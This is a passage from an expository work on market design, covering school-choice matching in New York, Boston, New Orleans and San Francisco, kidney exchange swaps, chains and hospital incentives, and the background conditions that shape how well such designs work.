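But pupil 3 now has justified envy, because A admitted pupil 2 ahead of her. No procedure could have avoided this envy and still given pupils 1 and 2 their first choices. Pupil 1 has the highest priority at A and pupil 2 has the highest at B, so to prevent justified envy, each must get that school or one they prefer. This means they must take A and B between them, which they can do in only two ways. One gives both pupils their second choice, and the other gives both their first choice but violates pupil 3's priority at A. Fairness in this sense can conflict with efficiency, and a district may have to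 decide which matters more.

The choice between deferred acceptance and top trading cycles depends on where the priorities come from. In Turkey, university places depend on a central exam, and the law requires that a higher score always beat a lower one, which is a reason to use deferred acceptance. In Columbus, Ohio, some schools guaranteed places to local children and ranked everybody else by lottery. Top trading cycles would still give those local children a place at least as good as the guaranteed one, and it could violate only the priorities set by lottery, which few people would consider a right.

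### New York, Boston and New Orleans

New York City was the first to hire the economists. Under its old system, more than 90,000 pupils a year could each list up to five of over 500 high school programmes, which then sent offers in three rounds of letters. *The New York City High School Match* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth) describes the same kind of congestion that hospitals had once faced. About 50,000 pupils received an offer in the first round, 17,000 of them more than one, and there was not enough time to offer the places they turned down to other pupils. According to Chalkbeat's *Why New York City's high school admissions process* (2015), about one in three pupils had no school until just before the school year began.

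Schools could see where applicants had ranked them, and some considered only those who had put them first. Schools also hid places from the central office to fill them later with pupils they preferred. One official said that a school with room for 100 new pupils might declare only 40 places.

New York's schools had hidden some of their places, which helped convince the designers that the schools were more like hospitals than like goods to be shared out. They chose deferred acceptance, with pupils applying to schools, because a stable matching would remove most of the schools' reason to hide places. The city introduced it in 2003 for pupils starting high school in 2004.

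| | Old system | First year of the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes a pupil could list | 5 | 12 |
| Pupils placed at a school they had not chosen | about 30,000 | about 3,000 |
| Pupils who enrolled somewhere other than their assigned school | 18.6% | 11.4% |
| Applicants who left the district after assignment | 8.5% | 6.4% |

The designers attribute much of the drop in unwanted placements to the longer lists and to giving each pupil only one offer. Longer lists alone cannot explain the improvement, because at least 3,000 more pupils than before got one of their first five choices.

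*The Welfare Effects of Coordinated Assignment* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Agarwal and Pathak, 2017) goes beyond these counts to estimate how much better off families were. It uses pupils' rankings to estimate how much they valued each programme, measured by how far they would travel for it. Its scale runs from sending every pupil to the nearest school with room to the highest total value that a planner who knew everyone's preferences could achieve. The new system got 80 per cent of the way up this scale. Even if families had played the old system about as well as possible, coordinating the offers produced a gain of about 45 per cent of the scale. Pupils travelled further than before, but they liked their schools enough to make up for it. The pupils whom officials would most likely have had to place under the old system gained the most, and their test scores and graduation rates also rose.

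The same study measured how much the conflict between fairness and efficiency mattered. Because schools break ties between pupils by lottery, deferred acceptance can miss the best matching without justified envy. Finding that matching would have added 0.6 per cent of the scale, and allowing justified envy in return for full efficiency would have added about another 2.7 per cent. In New York, at least, this conflict, which is central for theorists, mattered far less than having every school make its offers through one office. Two of the study's three authors had helped design the system, but the counts of unwanted placements support the same conclusion.

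Boston replaced its rule with deferred acceptance in 2005. A city task force had recommended top trading cycles, but officials doubted that a family should be able to trade away a priority it had only because a sibling attended a particular school. Their main argument for a strategy-proof procedure was that the old rule harmed parents who did not know how to rank schools strategically.

New Orleans at first chose efficiency over protecting priorities. Abdulkadiroglu, Che and colleagues (2017), in *Minimizing Justified Envy in School Choice*, report that in 2012 its Recovery School District became the first in the United States to offer charter and traditional public schools through one application, and the first to use top trading cycles. After one year the district switched to deferred acceptance, which protects priorities. All three cities therefore ended up with deferred acceptance, although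 top trading cycles is never less efficient.

### Families who misreport anyway

The welfare estimates for New York treat the submitted rankings as honest because deferred acceptance is strategy-proof. New York's version was not quite strategy-proof because pupils could list only 12 programmes. A pupil who would like to list more may do better to replace a programme they are unlikely to get into with a safer choice. Over 22,000 pupils used all 12 lines in the first year.

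People also misreport their preferences when they have nothing to gain. In a laboratory experiment by Yan Chen and Sönmez, subjects were honest much more often under deferred acceptance than under the Boston rule, but a substantial minority still misreported. Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer found clearer evidence in Israel's match for graduate programmes in psychology, which also used deferred acceptance. Applicants could rank the same place with and without a scholarship as separate options. Some ranked it higher without the scholarship, which can hardly have been their true preference.

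Part of the explanation may be that deferred acceptance is not obviously strategy-proof, unlike the television clock auction for the owner of a single station. Pupils have to understand that a rejection from one school does not hurt their chances at the next.

A family can also submit a poor ranking because it knows too little about the schools. Lee and Son (2023) estimated the effects of both problems in New York and found that poor information substantially lowered pupils' welfare, especially for Black and Hispanic pupils. A strategy-proof mechanism lets families rank schools by their true preferences without being disadvantaged, but it does not give them the information they need to form those preferences.

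### San Francisco's disappointment

In 2011 San Francisco introduced a strategy-proof system based on top trading cycles. The district wanted to reverse racial isolation in its schools, give pupils fair access to opportunities and make the process transparent. In December 2018 its school board voted to replace the system because segregation had increased and parents were unhappy. Many schools were more segregated than the neighbourhoods around them.

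In *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021) tried to find out why. They interviewed 13 parents, read 12 Reddit threads, and analysed the 2017 kindergarten applications of 4,594 children.

None of the parents felt they clearly understood the procedure. Many believed it was mostly or entirely random, although the lottery only broke ties. One said, "It could be bingo in the background for all I know." Other parents gave them conflicting advice, either to list as many schools as possible or to list only two to improve their chances at those schools. Under a strategy-proof rule, listing only two does not improve those chances and could leave a child without any school the family had chosen.

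The district gave extra priority to children from the areas whose schools had the lowest test scores. In one sense this worked very well:

| Kindergarten applicants, 2017 | With the extra priority | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to their first choice | 96% | 58% |
| Average number of schools listed | 5.5 | 11.6 |
| Pupils meeting the state's English standard at the school they enrolled in (average) | 45.0% | 57.2% |

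Children with the priority nearly always got their first choice, but they still went to schools with weaker results. Priority at a distant school is of little use to a family that can't get there. One parent without a car said an official had suggested a school three blocks uphill for a child with special needs. Families also looked for different things in a school, so the applicants to each school were divided by race and income before the procedure started.

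Robertson and colleagues suggest that the longer lists may be a sign of strategic behaviour among better-off families. This is weak evidence, as they partly acknowledge, because a family that is almost certain of its first choice has no reason to list many others. A long list can also be honest. Their interviews are more convincing evidence that parents were confused, but the sample had few low-income, Black or Hispanic parents, and every household they had details of included someone with a degree. The interviews therefore can't show whether families with less time and education found the system even harder, though they may well have.

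### Recommendations that don't defeat themselves

New York's pupils now choose from over 900 programmes. To help families choose, the city has shown each pupil since the 2024–25 admissions cycle whether their chance of admission to a given programme is high (at least 99 per cent), medium or low. These estimates assume that everyone else applies as before, so recommending good nearby programmes where a pupil's chance is high may be less safe than it seems.

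Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, simulated a fifth of the pupils who received recommendations ranking a recommended programme first. When every suitable pupil received every suitable recommendation, only 70 per cent of those who followed one got into the programme. Among pupils with one suitable programme nearby, the figure was about 52 per cent.

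To prevent this, Chiang and colleagues limited how many pupils were recommended each programme. They found the limits by running the match repeatedly on the previous year's applications, and favoured pupils who had few other options. In the simulation with these limits, 89 per cent of those who followed a recommendation got in, as did 76 per cent of those with one suitable programme. The limits cut the number of recommendations from 26,325 to 16,175 but raised the number of pupils who ended up at a recommended programme from 1,597 to 1,744.

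The researchers and the city then tested the method in a randomised trial in autumn 2025, with pupils at middle schools that had rarely sent anyone to high-performing high schools. Of the 444 pupils who were emailed recommendations, 16.4 per cent applied to a recommended programme. Of the 822 pupils in the control group, 10.5 per cent applied to a programme that the method would have recommended to them. Only about 25 of the emailed pupils (5.6 per cent) got a place at such a programme, compared with 3.3 per cent of the control group, and this difference (p = 0.071) could more easily be due to chance than the difference in applications.

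No programme rejected a pupil to whom it had been recommended, but with 444 pupils and 15 programmes, crowding was unlikely. The trial is good evidence that recommendations change where pupils apply, but the evidence that the limits would prevent congestion across the city still comes from simulation.

### Can better matching raise achievement?

Suppose advice worked perfectly and every family ranked schools by how much their child would learn there. Abdulkadiroglu, Pathak and Walters (2026), in *Who Gets What in Education*, estimated what New York would gain. They divided the result that pupil *i* would achieve at school *j* into three parts:

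*Yᵢⱼ = Aᵢ + Qⱼ + Mᵢⱼ*

Here *Aᵢ* is the pupil's general ability, *Qⱼ* is the school's average effect on all pupils, and *Mᵢⱼ* is any extra benefit from that pupil attending that school. Reassigning pupils can't change the average of *A*, or the average of *Q* if each school keeps the same number of pupils, because a pupil who moves to a better school takes someone else's place. Only the average of *M* can improve. In New York, the variance of *Q* was about ten times the variance of *M*, so most of the difference between schools was in effects that reassignment can redistribute among pupils but can't raise on average.

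They then simulated four policies. The last column shows what share of the city's high schools would have to close, starting with the least effective, to match each policy's gain in maths, if the most effective schools could take on the lost places.

| Policy | Gain in maths (standard deviations) | Gain in graduation (percentage points) | Closures with the same effect on maths |
|---|---|---|---|
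| Families rank schools by effectiveness | 0.04 | 1.5 | 7% |
| Schools favour the pupils who would benefit most | 0.05 | 1.6 | 8% |
| Both | 0.07 | 2.1 | 10% |
| A planner assigns everyone to maximise achievement | 0.09 | 3.8 | 13% |

A single family could gain much more than the figure in the first row. If families ranked schools by effectiveness, the average effect of pupils' first-choice schools would rise from 0.08 to 0.64 standard deviations. But if every family did this, they would apply to much the same schools and few would get in. The planner's assignment would also be very unpopular. Pupils would travel 9.4 miles on average instead of about three, and the share attending schools where at least 90 per cent of pupils are Black or Hispanic would rise from 46 to 75 per cent.

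New York closed 42 of the 294 high schools in the study, or 14 per cent, between 2008 and 2017, so closures on this scale are realistic. The comparison depends on where the new places go. If the city spread them over all the remaining schools, it would have to close 11 per cent instead of 7 to match the first policy. The estimates also come from pupils who were in eighth grade between 2003 and 2007, and they assume that a school stays equally effective whoever attends it, which is a big assumption for policies that would move most of the city's pupils.

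These modest gains are compatible with the large welfare gains from the 2003 reform, because the earlier study measured whether pupils got schools they wanted. Most families do not choose mainly by how much a school improves results.

### Whose idea of fairness?

Removing justified envy protects whatever priorities a district starts with. If children who live nearby have priority, and houses near a good school are expensive, a poor child from across the city may envy a richer one who was admitted. That envy is not justified under the formal definition, because the richer child has higher priority. A procedure can therefore be fair in the economists' sense and still pass on an advantage that parents bought with their house.

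The designers can answer that priorities are an input that a district can change. In 2023–24, more than 40 New York high schools gave priority to groups such as low-income pupils or English learners. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez showed that both of their procedures can include quotas for different groups of pupils and remain strategy-proof. They had racial quotas in mind, which the Supreme Court has since made much harder to use.

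However, new priorities can't create more good places. Abdulkadiroglu, Pathak and Walters found that when a variant of the planner's assignment put the lowest-scoring quarter of pupils first, those pupils' maths scores rose by 0.41 standard deviations, while other pupils' scores fell. When the planner could only rearrange the places that the low scorers already had, the low scorers gained almost nothing. New York's designers wrote in their first report on the match that the city "needs more good schools" but that a better procedure could still get more pupils into schools they wanted.

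A deeper objection concerns who decides what counts as success. *The normative gap* (Hitzig, 2019) uses Boston's redesign to argue that mechanism design can put an elaborate ideal theory of justice into practice. Ideal theories describe what justice would require in a well-ordered society, while non-ideal theories address what to do in a society that is already unjust. In a matching procedure, the best possible outcome is defined as every pupil getting their first choice. In Robertson and colleagues' summary of the argument, economists often present this as objectively optimal, although it is only one of many ways to distribute education and may not be the district's goal. The formal definition can then replace the public's idea of justice without anyone having voted for it.

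Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez left the choice between their two procedures to policymakers, and Boston's officials overruled the task force for a moral reason. That is a good reply to Hitzig on the choice between fairness and efficiency, but not a full one, because both procedures use families' own rankings as the standard for a good result. San Francisco's first aim was to reduce segregation. When rankings differ by race and income, a procedure that satisfies them will not do that unless the district also builds the aim into its priorities or quotas.

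## Exchanging kidneys without money

Almost every country forbids paying for a kidney. In the United States, the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 makes it a crime to transfer an organ for "valuable consideration". Anyone designing a better system therefore had to address a severe shortage without using prices. Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues (2019), in *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange*, report that almost 100,000 Americans were waiting for a kidney from a dead donor. Each year, about 13,000 received one and another 5,500 got a kidney from a living donor, while about 8,000 died or became too ill for surgery.

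Healthy people can live with one kidney, so many patients have a relative or friend who is willing to donate. But often the patient's body would reject that person's kidney. Kidney exchange lets patients in this position trade donors.

### Repugnance as a limit on markets

Roth calls a transaction repugnant when everyone involved wants it but other people think it should not be allowed, for moral or religious reasons. He develops the idea in his 2026 book *Moral Economics*. A ban is harder to enforce when both sides want the deal. According to a Stanford University article about the book (2026), hiring a killer is very rare while buying illegal drugs is common, because nobody wants to be murdered but drug users want drugs and find ways to get them.

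Kidney sales fit the definition. The economists Gary Becker and Julio Elías argued that paying living donors could eliminate the waiting list. Opponents fear that payment would push poor people into an operation they would otherwise refuse, and some think no part of the body should have a price. Roth's book is open to changing such bans. *Felix Salmon, at Bloomberg, reviews Moral Economics* (Roth, 2026) quotes a review that sums up the book as an argument that decriminalising taboo markets can save lives. But when Roth began working on kidneys with Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver, he took the ban as fixed.

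Even a swap was legally doubtful, because a kidney given in return for a kidney might count as valuable consideration. Roth recounts that the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), which runs the national transplant network, published a legal opinion that swaps were lawful, and that the Justice Department agreed in March 2007. Congress settled the matter that December with the Norwood Act, which allows swaps among two or more pairs and calls them "paired donation", avoiding the word "exchange".

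### Two-way and three-way swaps

A donor and a patient have to be compatible in two ways. Blood can carry an antigen called A, one called B, both or neither, and patients reject a kidney with an antigen that their own blood lacks. Type O blood has neither, so a type O kidney can go to a patient of any blood type, but a type O patient can receive only a type O kidney. The patient must also have no antibodies against certain proteins in the donor's tissue. Some patients, whom doctors call highly sensitised, have antibodies against almost every donor.

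Suppose three patients each have a willing donor who cannot donate to them:

| Patient | Patient's blood type | Donor's blood type | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | A | B | Blood type |
| Omar | B | O | Antibodies |
| Priya | O | A | Blood type |

If there are no other antibody problems, Lena and Omar can swap donors. Surgeons usually perform all the operations in a swap at the same time, which takes four operating rooms for two pairs. If Lena received her kidney first, her donor might back out, and nobody could legally force him to continue. Omar would still need a kidney, and his donor would no longer have one to give.

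A two-way swap requires each donor to suit the other patient, which economists call a double coincidence of wants. Money removes this requirement in ordinary trade, and longer loops partly remove it in kidney exchange. Priya cannot swap with Omar or Lena alone, because Priya's donor does not suit Omar and Lena's donor does not suit Priya. But all three patients can get a kidney if Omar's donor gives to Priya, Priya's donor gives to Lena and Lena's donor gives to Omar. This loop produces three transplants instead of two by sending the type O kidney to the only patient who needs that type, though it takes six operating rooms.

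### How surgeons changed the design

The first American exchange took place in 2000, between two pairs at Rhode Island Hospital. *Kidney Exchange* (Roth, Sönmez and Ünver, 2004) proposed a much larger system based on top trading cycles, with patients trading donors as pupils would trade priorities. Each patient ranked the available kidneys, and could also give up their donor's kidney for a place near the top of the waiting list for kidneys from dead donors. This second option created chains that ended at the list. If the clearinghouse always picked the longest chain, a patient could sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking, but picking chains by a fixed order of priority kept the procedure strategy-proof.

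They simulated groups of 100 patients, each with a willing donor. Without chains to the waiting list, the results were:

| | Patients who got a living donor's kidney | Pairs in the longest loop over 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| No exchange | 55% | – |
| Two-way swaps | 74% | 2 |
| Trading cycles | 88% | 15 |

Longer loops explain only part of the rise from 74 to 88 per cent. In the trading-cycles simulation, patients who could have used their own donor's kidney also joined to get a better match, which brought many useful donors into the pool. Such patients seldom join real exchanges.

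A loop of 15 pairs would need 30 operating rooms at once. When the economists Roth, Sönmez and Ünver took their idea to transplant surgeons in New England, it became clear that two-way swaps were the likely first step. *Pairwise Kidney Exchange* reports that the surgeons also thought patients should treat all compatible kidneys as equally good. European research had found that kidneys with closer tissue matches lasted longer, but American studies had found little difference among compatible kidneys from living donors.

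The shortage of operating rooms and this medical judgement together removed the need for trading cycles. If every compatible kidney is equally good, patients have no reason to rank them, and the clearinghouse only has to find the largest possible set of two-way swaps. Mathematicians had found a fast way to do this in the 1960s. The clearinghouse can also favour high-priority patients without reducing the number of transplants. It goes down the priority list and includes each patient it can match without dropping someone already included.

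The economists helped surgeons found the New England Program for Kidney Exchange in 2005. That program and the Ohio-based Alliance for Paired Donation both began with two-way swaps. They later allowed three-way swaps, after further studies showed that these added transplants without requiring much more surgical capacity. But three-way swaps made choosing the swaps a harder computation, and no known method solves every case quickly, as with fitting television stations into channels.

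The clearinghouses turned to integer programming, a form of optimisation that can handle yes-or-no decisions. The National Kidney Registry, then the largest American exchange platform, chooses transplants to maximise

*Σ wⱼₖ xⱼₖ*

where *xⱼₖ* is 1 if donor *k* gives to patient *j* and 0 if not, *wⱼₖ* is the weight the registry gives that transplant, and the sum covers all compatible combinations. Nobody may take part in more than one transplant, a donor with a paired patient gives only if that patient receives a kidney, and a loop may include at most three pairs. There are too many possible long loops to list in advance. When Agarwal and colleagues simulated the registry, they first solved the problem without the limit on length, then banned the long loops that appeared and solved it again.

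Theorists are still reducing the worst-case time for finding an exact solution. *A Faster Deterministic Algorithm for Kidney Exchange via Representative Set* (Tian and Xiao, 2026) gives a method whose running time grows roughly as 6.855*ᵗ*, where *t* is the number of transplants, down from 14.34*ᵗ* in 2024. For ten transplants, the new bound is about 1,600 times lower.

### Chains that begin with a gift

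An altruistic donor, who offers a kidney to a stranger, can start a chain. The patient who receives that kidney has a donor of their own, who then gives to the next patient, and so on. The last kidney usually goes to someone without a donor.

Surgeons do not have to perform all the operations in a chain at once, because each pair receives a kidney before it gives one. If a donor backs out, the next patient loses an expected transplant but still has a donor to trade. In a loop, though, a pair could give a kidney and get nothing. In 2006, Roth and his colleagues proposed spreading chains over time, and an early chain of this kind produced ten transplants over eight months.

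Chains therefore eased the shortage of operating rooms, and donors have rarely backed out. By the time Agarwal and colleagues studied the National Kidney Registry, chains accounted for about 90 per cent of its transplants, and most chains included four or five transplants. An altruistic donor adds fewer transplants than the chain contains, because many patients in it could have received a kidney through a loop instead. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that an altruistic donor with type O blood adds 1.74 transplants.

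### Why hospitals hide their easiest patients

The early designs aimed to ensure that patients and their surgeons would not lose out by reporting truthfully. As laboratories standardised blood tests, patients and surgeons had less to misreport. But hospitals still had important private information, because they knew which patient-donor pairs they had and could choose which to register.

*Free riding and participation in large scale, multi-hospital kidney exchange* (Ashlagi and Roth, 2014) analyses this choice. Suppose one hospital has two pairs, a1 and a2, that can swap with each other, and another hospital has a pair, b, that can swap only with a2. If a national clearinghouse matches a2 with b, the patient in a1 gets no kidney. The first hospital could have treated both its patients, so it does better by hiding both pairs and arranging the swap itself.

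The clearinghouse has broken the participation constraint for that hospital. In this example it could have avoided this by matching a1 with a2, which also produces two transplants. But suppose the second hospital has two pairs that cannot swap with each other but can form a three-way loop with a2. The loop gives three patients a kidney, while guaranteeing the first hospital at least as many transplants as it could arrange alone limits the total to two.

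With three-way swaps, such guarantees could halve the number of transplants in the worst case. But in Ashlagi and Roth's simulations of 16 hospitals with about ten pairs each, they reduced the average total only from 88.8 transplants to 88.1. The loss was small because in a large pool there is usually another way to serve a hospital's patients.

Ashlagi and Roth also propose a bonus for hospitals that register their easy pairs, which they compare to a frequent-flyer programme. In a large market, registering every pair would then be close to each hospital's best choice if the others did the same, which is an approximate form of incentive compatibility. Roth, Sönmez and Ünver had already shown that no efficient mechanism can be strategy-proof in this setting.

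Hospitals were already holding pairs back. Michael Rees, the director of the Alliance for Paired Donation, told Ashlagi and Roth that "competing matches at home centers is becoming a real problem". Partly for this reason, the national pilot programme that UNOS started in 2010 arranged very few transplants in its first years.

### Counting the lost transplants

Agarwal and colleagues combined national transplant records from 2008 to 2014 with data from the three largest American platforms. They found that 62 per cent of exchange transplants took place within a single hospital, without any of these platforms.

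To see why this wastes kidneys, consider a large pool with only blood types A and O. Call a pair A–O if the patient is type A and the donor is type O, and let *q* be the number of pairs of each kind. If A–O pairs are scarcer than O–A pairs, as they are in practice, the largest possible number of transplants is approximately

*f = 2q(A–O) + q(A–A) + q(O–O) + 0 × q(O–A)*

An A–O pair adds two transplants because it can swap with an O–A pair that would otherwise go unmatched. A–A pairs can swap with each other, as can O–O pairs, so each adds one. Another O–A pair adds none, because there are already too many for the available type O donors.

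Suppose a hospital has two A–O pairs. If they swap with each other, the hospital gets two transplants. If it registers them with a platform, each has about an 80 per cent chance of a match, so the hospital can expect only 1.6. A hospital that cares only about its own patients will therefore keep both pairs to itself, even though registering them would make four transplants possible nationally in this model, and just under three in a more realistic simulation.

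The records show the same kind of waste. In exchanges within hospitals, 22.8 per cent of type O donors gave to patients with other blood types, compared with 6.5 per cent at the National Kidney Registry. About half of the registry cases involved highly sensitised patients, who may have had no other option.

Agarwal and colleagues then simulated the registry's daily operations to see how the number of transplants depends on the size of the pool. The registry produced 0.51 transplants per donor. By their estimate, the median hospital had about nine donors a year and produced 0.16 transplants per donor. Even the largest single-hospital programme, in San Antonio, produced only 0.42. If every hospital had matched the registry's rate, the country would have gained about 500 transplants a year on top of the 800 it had, or 240 by their conservative estimate.

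These totals are less certain than the evidence of misused type O kidneys, a problem that alone accounts for about 250 lost transplants over all seven years. The researchers could not see which patients and donors each hospital had, so they inferred the size of its pool from the transplants it performed. But when they changed their assumptions about the mix of patients, their main estimate stayed above 430 a year. The conservative figure also leaves out most of the hospitals that belonged to the registry.

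### Paying hospitals in transplants

Agarwal and colleagues propose a points system to encourage hospitals to register the pairs that help others most. A hospital would lose a point whenever one of its patients received a transplant and earn points whenever a donor it had registered gave a kidney. It would earn more for the kinds of donors and pairs that make more transplants possible. For example, it would earn 1.88 points for an altruistic donor with type O blood.

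The platform can reward hospitals without reducing the total number of transplants. It always has more O–A pairs than it can match, so it can choose to match one from a hospital with many points. Points would serve some of the functions of prices for hospitals, without any payment to donors.

Better rewards would recover only about 55 to 120 transplants a year under the study's assumptions about how strongly hospitals respond. The other problem is that hospitals bear most of the costs of exchange but get only a small part of the benefit. A transplant brings a hospital between $100,000 and $160,000 in revenue, most of which covers costs. The transplant is worth over $1 million to society in longer, healthier life and savings on dialysis. The National Kidney Registry charged hospitals about $10,000 a year plus $4,000 per transplant. These fees are small compared with the value of a transplant,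 but together with the paperwork they may deter hospitals. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend that Medicare and private insurers subsidise participation.

The government could also require hospitals to use a national platform, as Britain, the Netherlands and Canada do. But a badly enforced rule could reduce the number of transplants. If a hospital values a transplant at $50,000 and the platform can match half of the registered pairs, each registration is worth $25,000 to the hospital. If registering a pair costs more than that in fees and staff time, and the rule forbids internal swaps, the hospital will stop doing exchanges. A subsidy would reduce this risk. By 2019 the National Kidney Registry had begun to experiment with points, and some private insurers had started to cover the costs of exchange.

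### How far exchange has spread

Official records used by Agarwal and colleagues show that exchange transplants in the United States rose from about 400 in 2008 to 800 in 2014. The total was still around 800 in 2017, when exchanges made up about 15 per cent of kidney transplants from living donors. By 2026 the share had risen to around 30 per cent, according to Thought Economics, which interviewed Roth about his book.

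Kidney exchange is also growing elsewhere. In October 2026, Roth's blog had posts on Hungary's first three-way exchange and on national exchange in India. Countries that cooperate can run into the same problem as hospitals that do. When Italy, Spain and Portugal began arranging exchanges together, each country matched its own patients first and left those who were harder to match for the shared pool.

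### Who gets priority

Maximising transplants favours some patients over others. In Ashlagi and Roth's model of a large pool, the matching that produces the most transplants leaves out every type O patient whose donor is type AB, because these patients need the scarcest kind of kidney and their donors offer the least useful kind. Doctors are sometimes uncomfortable with a rule that excludes a group they can identify in advance.

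Exchanges with the waiting list raised a similar concern. New England carried out 17 of them between 2001 and 2003, compared with four two-way swaps. The patient who gained priority was often type O, while the donated kidney was usually another type. Type O patients without a donor then had to wait behind that patient and could not use the donated kidney.

Roth and his co-authors answered that a larger exchange would help type O patients overall. In their simulations with 100 pairs, their full design cut the number of type O patients who had a donor but still joined the ordinary waiting list from about 22 to 6. About four others moved to the front of that list. They acknowledged that this would do less for people who had already waited for years than for those who joined later.

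Platforms can also favour particular patients through the weights in their software. The National Kidney Registry gives extra weight to patients and donors who are hard to match, though this usually only breaks ties between solutions with the same number of transplants. Committees often choose such weights without a systematic method. Freedman, Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried to derive them from public opinion instead. They asked people which attributes, such as medical condition or lifestyle, were acceptable grounds for priority. They then asked people to choose one patient from each of several pairs of profiles, and calculated weights from the answers.

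In simulations, the weights clearly changed which kinds of patients received kidneys, compared with a system that gave nobody priority. But the exact numbers mattered little as long as the order of the profiles stayed the same, so a committee could concentrate on ranking the profiles. The method makes the basis of that ranking easier to inspect, but the ranking may still be unjust. People may, for example, judge a patient's lifestyle harshly without knowing much about how the patient became ill. Someone also has to decide whom to survey and whether a majority's view justifies making a patient wait.

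### Global kidney exchange

A more bitter dispute concerns patients in poor countries who have a willing donor but cannot afford a transplant. Roth spoke in Geneva in 2017 about a Philippine couple who had joined an American chain in 2015. They flew to the United States, where the husband received a kidney from an altruistic donor. His wife, who had been willing to give him one of hers, then gave it to an American patient.

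Supporters of global kidney exchange want to make such cases routine. Compared with dialysis, a transplant saves Medicare about $270,000, money that could pay for a foreign couple's operations and later care. The American patient gets a kidney, and so does the foreign patient, who might otherwise die for lack of money. Supporters argue that the foreign donor gives up no more than an American donor in an ordinary swap and donates for the same reason. On this view, turning the couple away to protect them from exploitation leaves them worse off.

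Opponents reply that a compatible couple needs money, not another donor, so the programme in effect buys the wife's kidney with medical treatment. They worry that a poor donor may find it hard to refuse to donate when a relative's life is at stake, and that brokers could pass off paid strangers as relatives. Patients also need anti-rejection drugs for as long as the kidney lasts, and may lose access to them if the funding runs out. Some say rich countries should help poor ones build their own transplant services instead of selecting patients whose donors are useful to the rich countries.

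The objection about payment does not show that the couple are worse off, since they can refuse the offer. Coercion and poor aftercare could leave them worse off, and judging those risks would require following many donors and patients for years. Family pressure also exists in ordinary living donation, but it is harder to check for when the donor lives in another country and speaks another language. The law offers little guidance on these cases, because the Norwood Act defines paired donation as an arrangement for donors who are biologically incompatible with their intended recipients, which excludes couples whose only obstacle is money.

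## What the designers had to assume, and a market where the assumptions failed

Kidney platforms had to win over hospitals that could always arrange swaps of their own. The FCC was in an easier position, since nobody else could issue spectrum licences. Differences like this had little to do with how clever the rules were, but they did much to decide how well each design worked. Eight background conditions mattered in all five cases:

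| Condition | Doctors | Spectrum sales | Television buyback | Schools | Kidneys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bounded set of participants and goods | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| A goal settled by a legitimate body | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Authority to set rules and keep to them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Preferences that exist beforehand and can be reported | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
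| Voluntary participation that pays | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Enforceable outcomes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Small effects on outsiders | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Measurable results, so that the rules can be repaired | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. Where a condition was missing, the designers usually knew it and looked for a way round it.

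Congress settled the goal in detail only for the television auction, where it even specified what a station owned. In the earlier spectrum sales, the designers had to balance several goals themselves. The doctors' match belonged to a private association, and Congress stepped in only after residents sued. School boards had the clearest democratic authority, but San Francisco's board wanted less segregation and instead got a procedure that satisfied families' rankings. Hitzig criticised this kind of substitution.

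Kidney platforms had the least authority, and the economists proposed guarantees and points to make up for it. Television stations also joined voluntarily, but Congress had already removed their power to hold out.

Reporting preferences was hardest for mobile companies that were still working out what licences were worth, and for families who knew too little about the schools. Open rounds of bidding helped the companies, but no matching procedure could make up for what the families didn't know.

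Simultaneous operations and chains limited the harm a kidney donor could do by backing out. The FCC relied on deposits and penalties, which did not stop NextWave from keeping its licences through bankruptcy.

Outsiders had no say in any of the five mechanisms. At best, officials protected them with fixed limits, such as the cap on how much interference a television audience could suffer.

The doctors' match and the school systems run every year, so their operators can compare results and adjust the rules. The television auction has run only once, so Leyton-Brown and colleagues used simulations instead. They found that a simple method of choosing how much spectrum to clear did nearly as well as knowing the right amount in advance.

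### Thickness, congestion and safety

In *What have we learned from market design?*, Roth (2008) drew from his experience three requirements for a marketplace. It needs thickness, meaning enough of the people who might want to trade with one another. It has to overcome the congestion that a crowd creates, so that participants have time to consider enough alternatives. And it has to be safe to use simply, so that people do not do better by dealing elsewhere or by engaging in burdensome strategic behavior.

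The doctors' market had trouble with all three at different times, first through early hiring, then short deadlines, and later couples who left the Match. Kidney exchange first lacked thickness and later became unsafe for hospitals with easy-to-match pairs. The urgent problem in school admissions was congestion in New York and safety in Boston.

Early trading is an old problem. Roth cites medieval English rules that banned buying provisions in Norwich before the cathedral bell rang for mass, and buying salmon in Berwick between sunset and sunrise. Such rules kept buyers and sellers in the market at the same hours.

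Roth's list applies to the spectrum auctions too. Offering all the licences at once made the market thick, but the exposure problem made it unsafe for some bidders. The list is less useful for judging whether a marketplace has the right goal or harms people outside it.

### The Wilson doctrine

A mechanism's safety also depends on how much its designer and participants have to know. In the 1980s Robert Wilson criticised game theorists for assuming that everybody knows what everybody else believes. Economists now call it the Wilson doctrine that a mechanism's rules should not depend on detailed knowledge of participants' beliefs.

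Myerson's minimum price of 50, for example, was right only for bidders whose values range evenly from 0 to 100. If the values lie between 0 and 40, the item never sells. In both cases, a second-price auction with no minimum gives the item to the bidder who values it most, if bidders are honest. It may earn less than a rule built on correct beliefs about bidders' values, but it still sells the item when those beliefs are wrong.

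Deferred acceptance and the television clock mostly follow the doctrine, because pupils and owners of single stations do not need to guess what others will do. The FCC departed from it when it lowered its offers to stations with small audiences, because whether this saved money depended on what the stations were worth.

The doctrine offers little protection against a seller large enough to move the price. This became a serious problem in California's new electricity market, for which Wilson wrote auction rules. Stanford Business School's *New auction rules will govern the way California consumers buy power* announced his work before the market opened.

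### How California designed half a market

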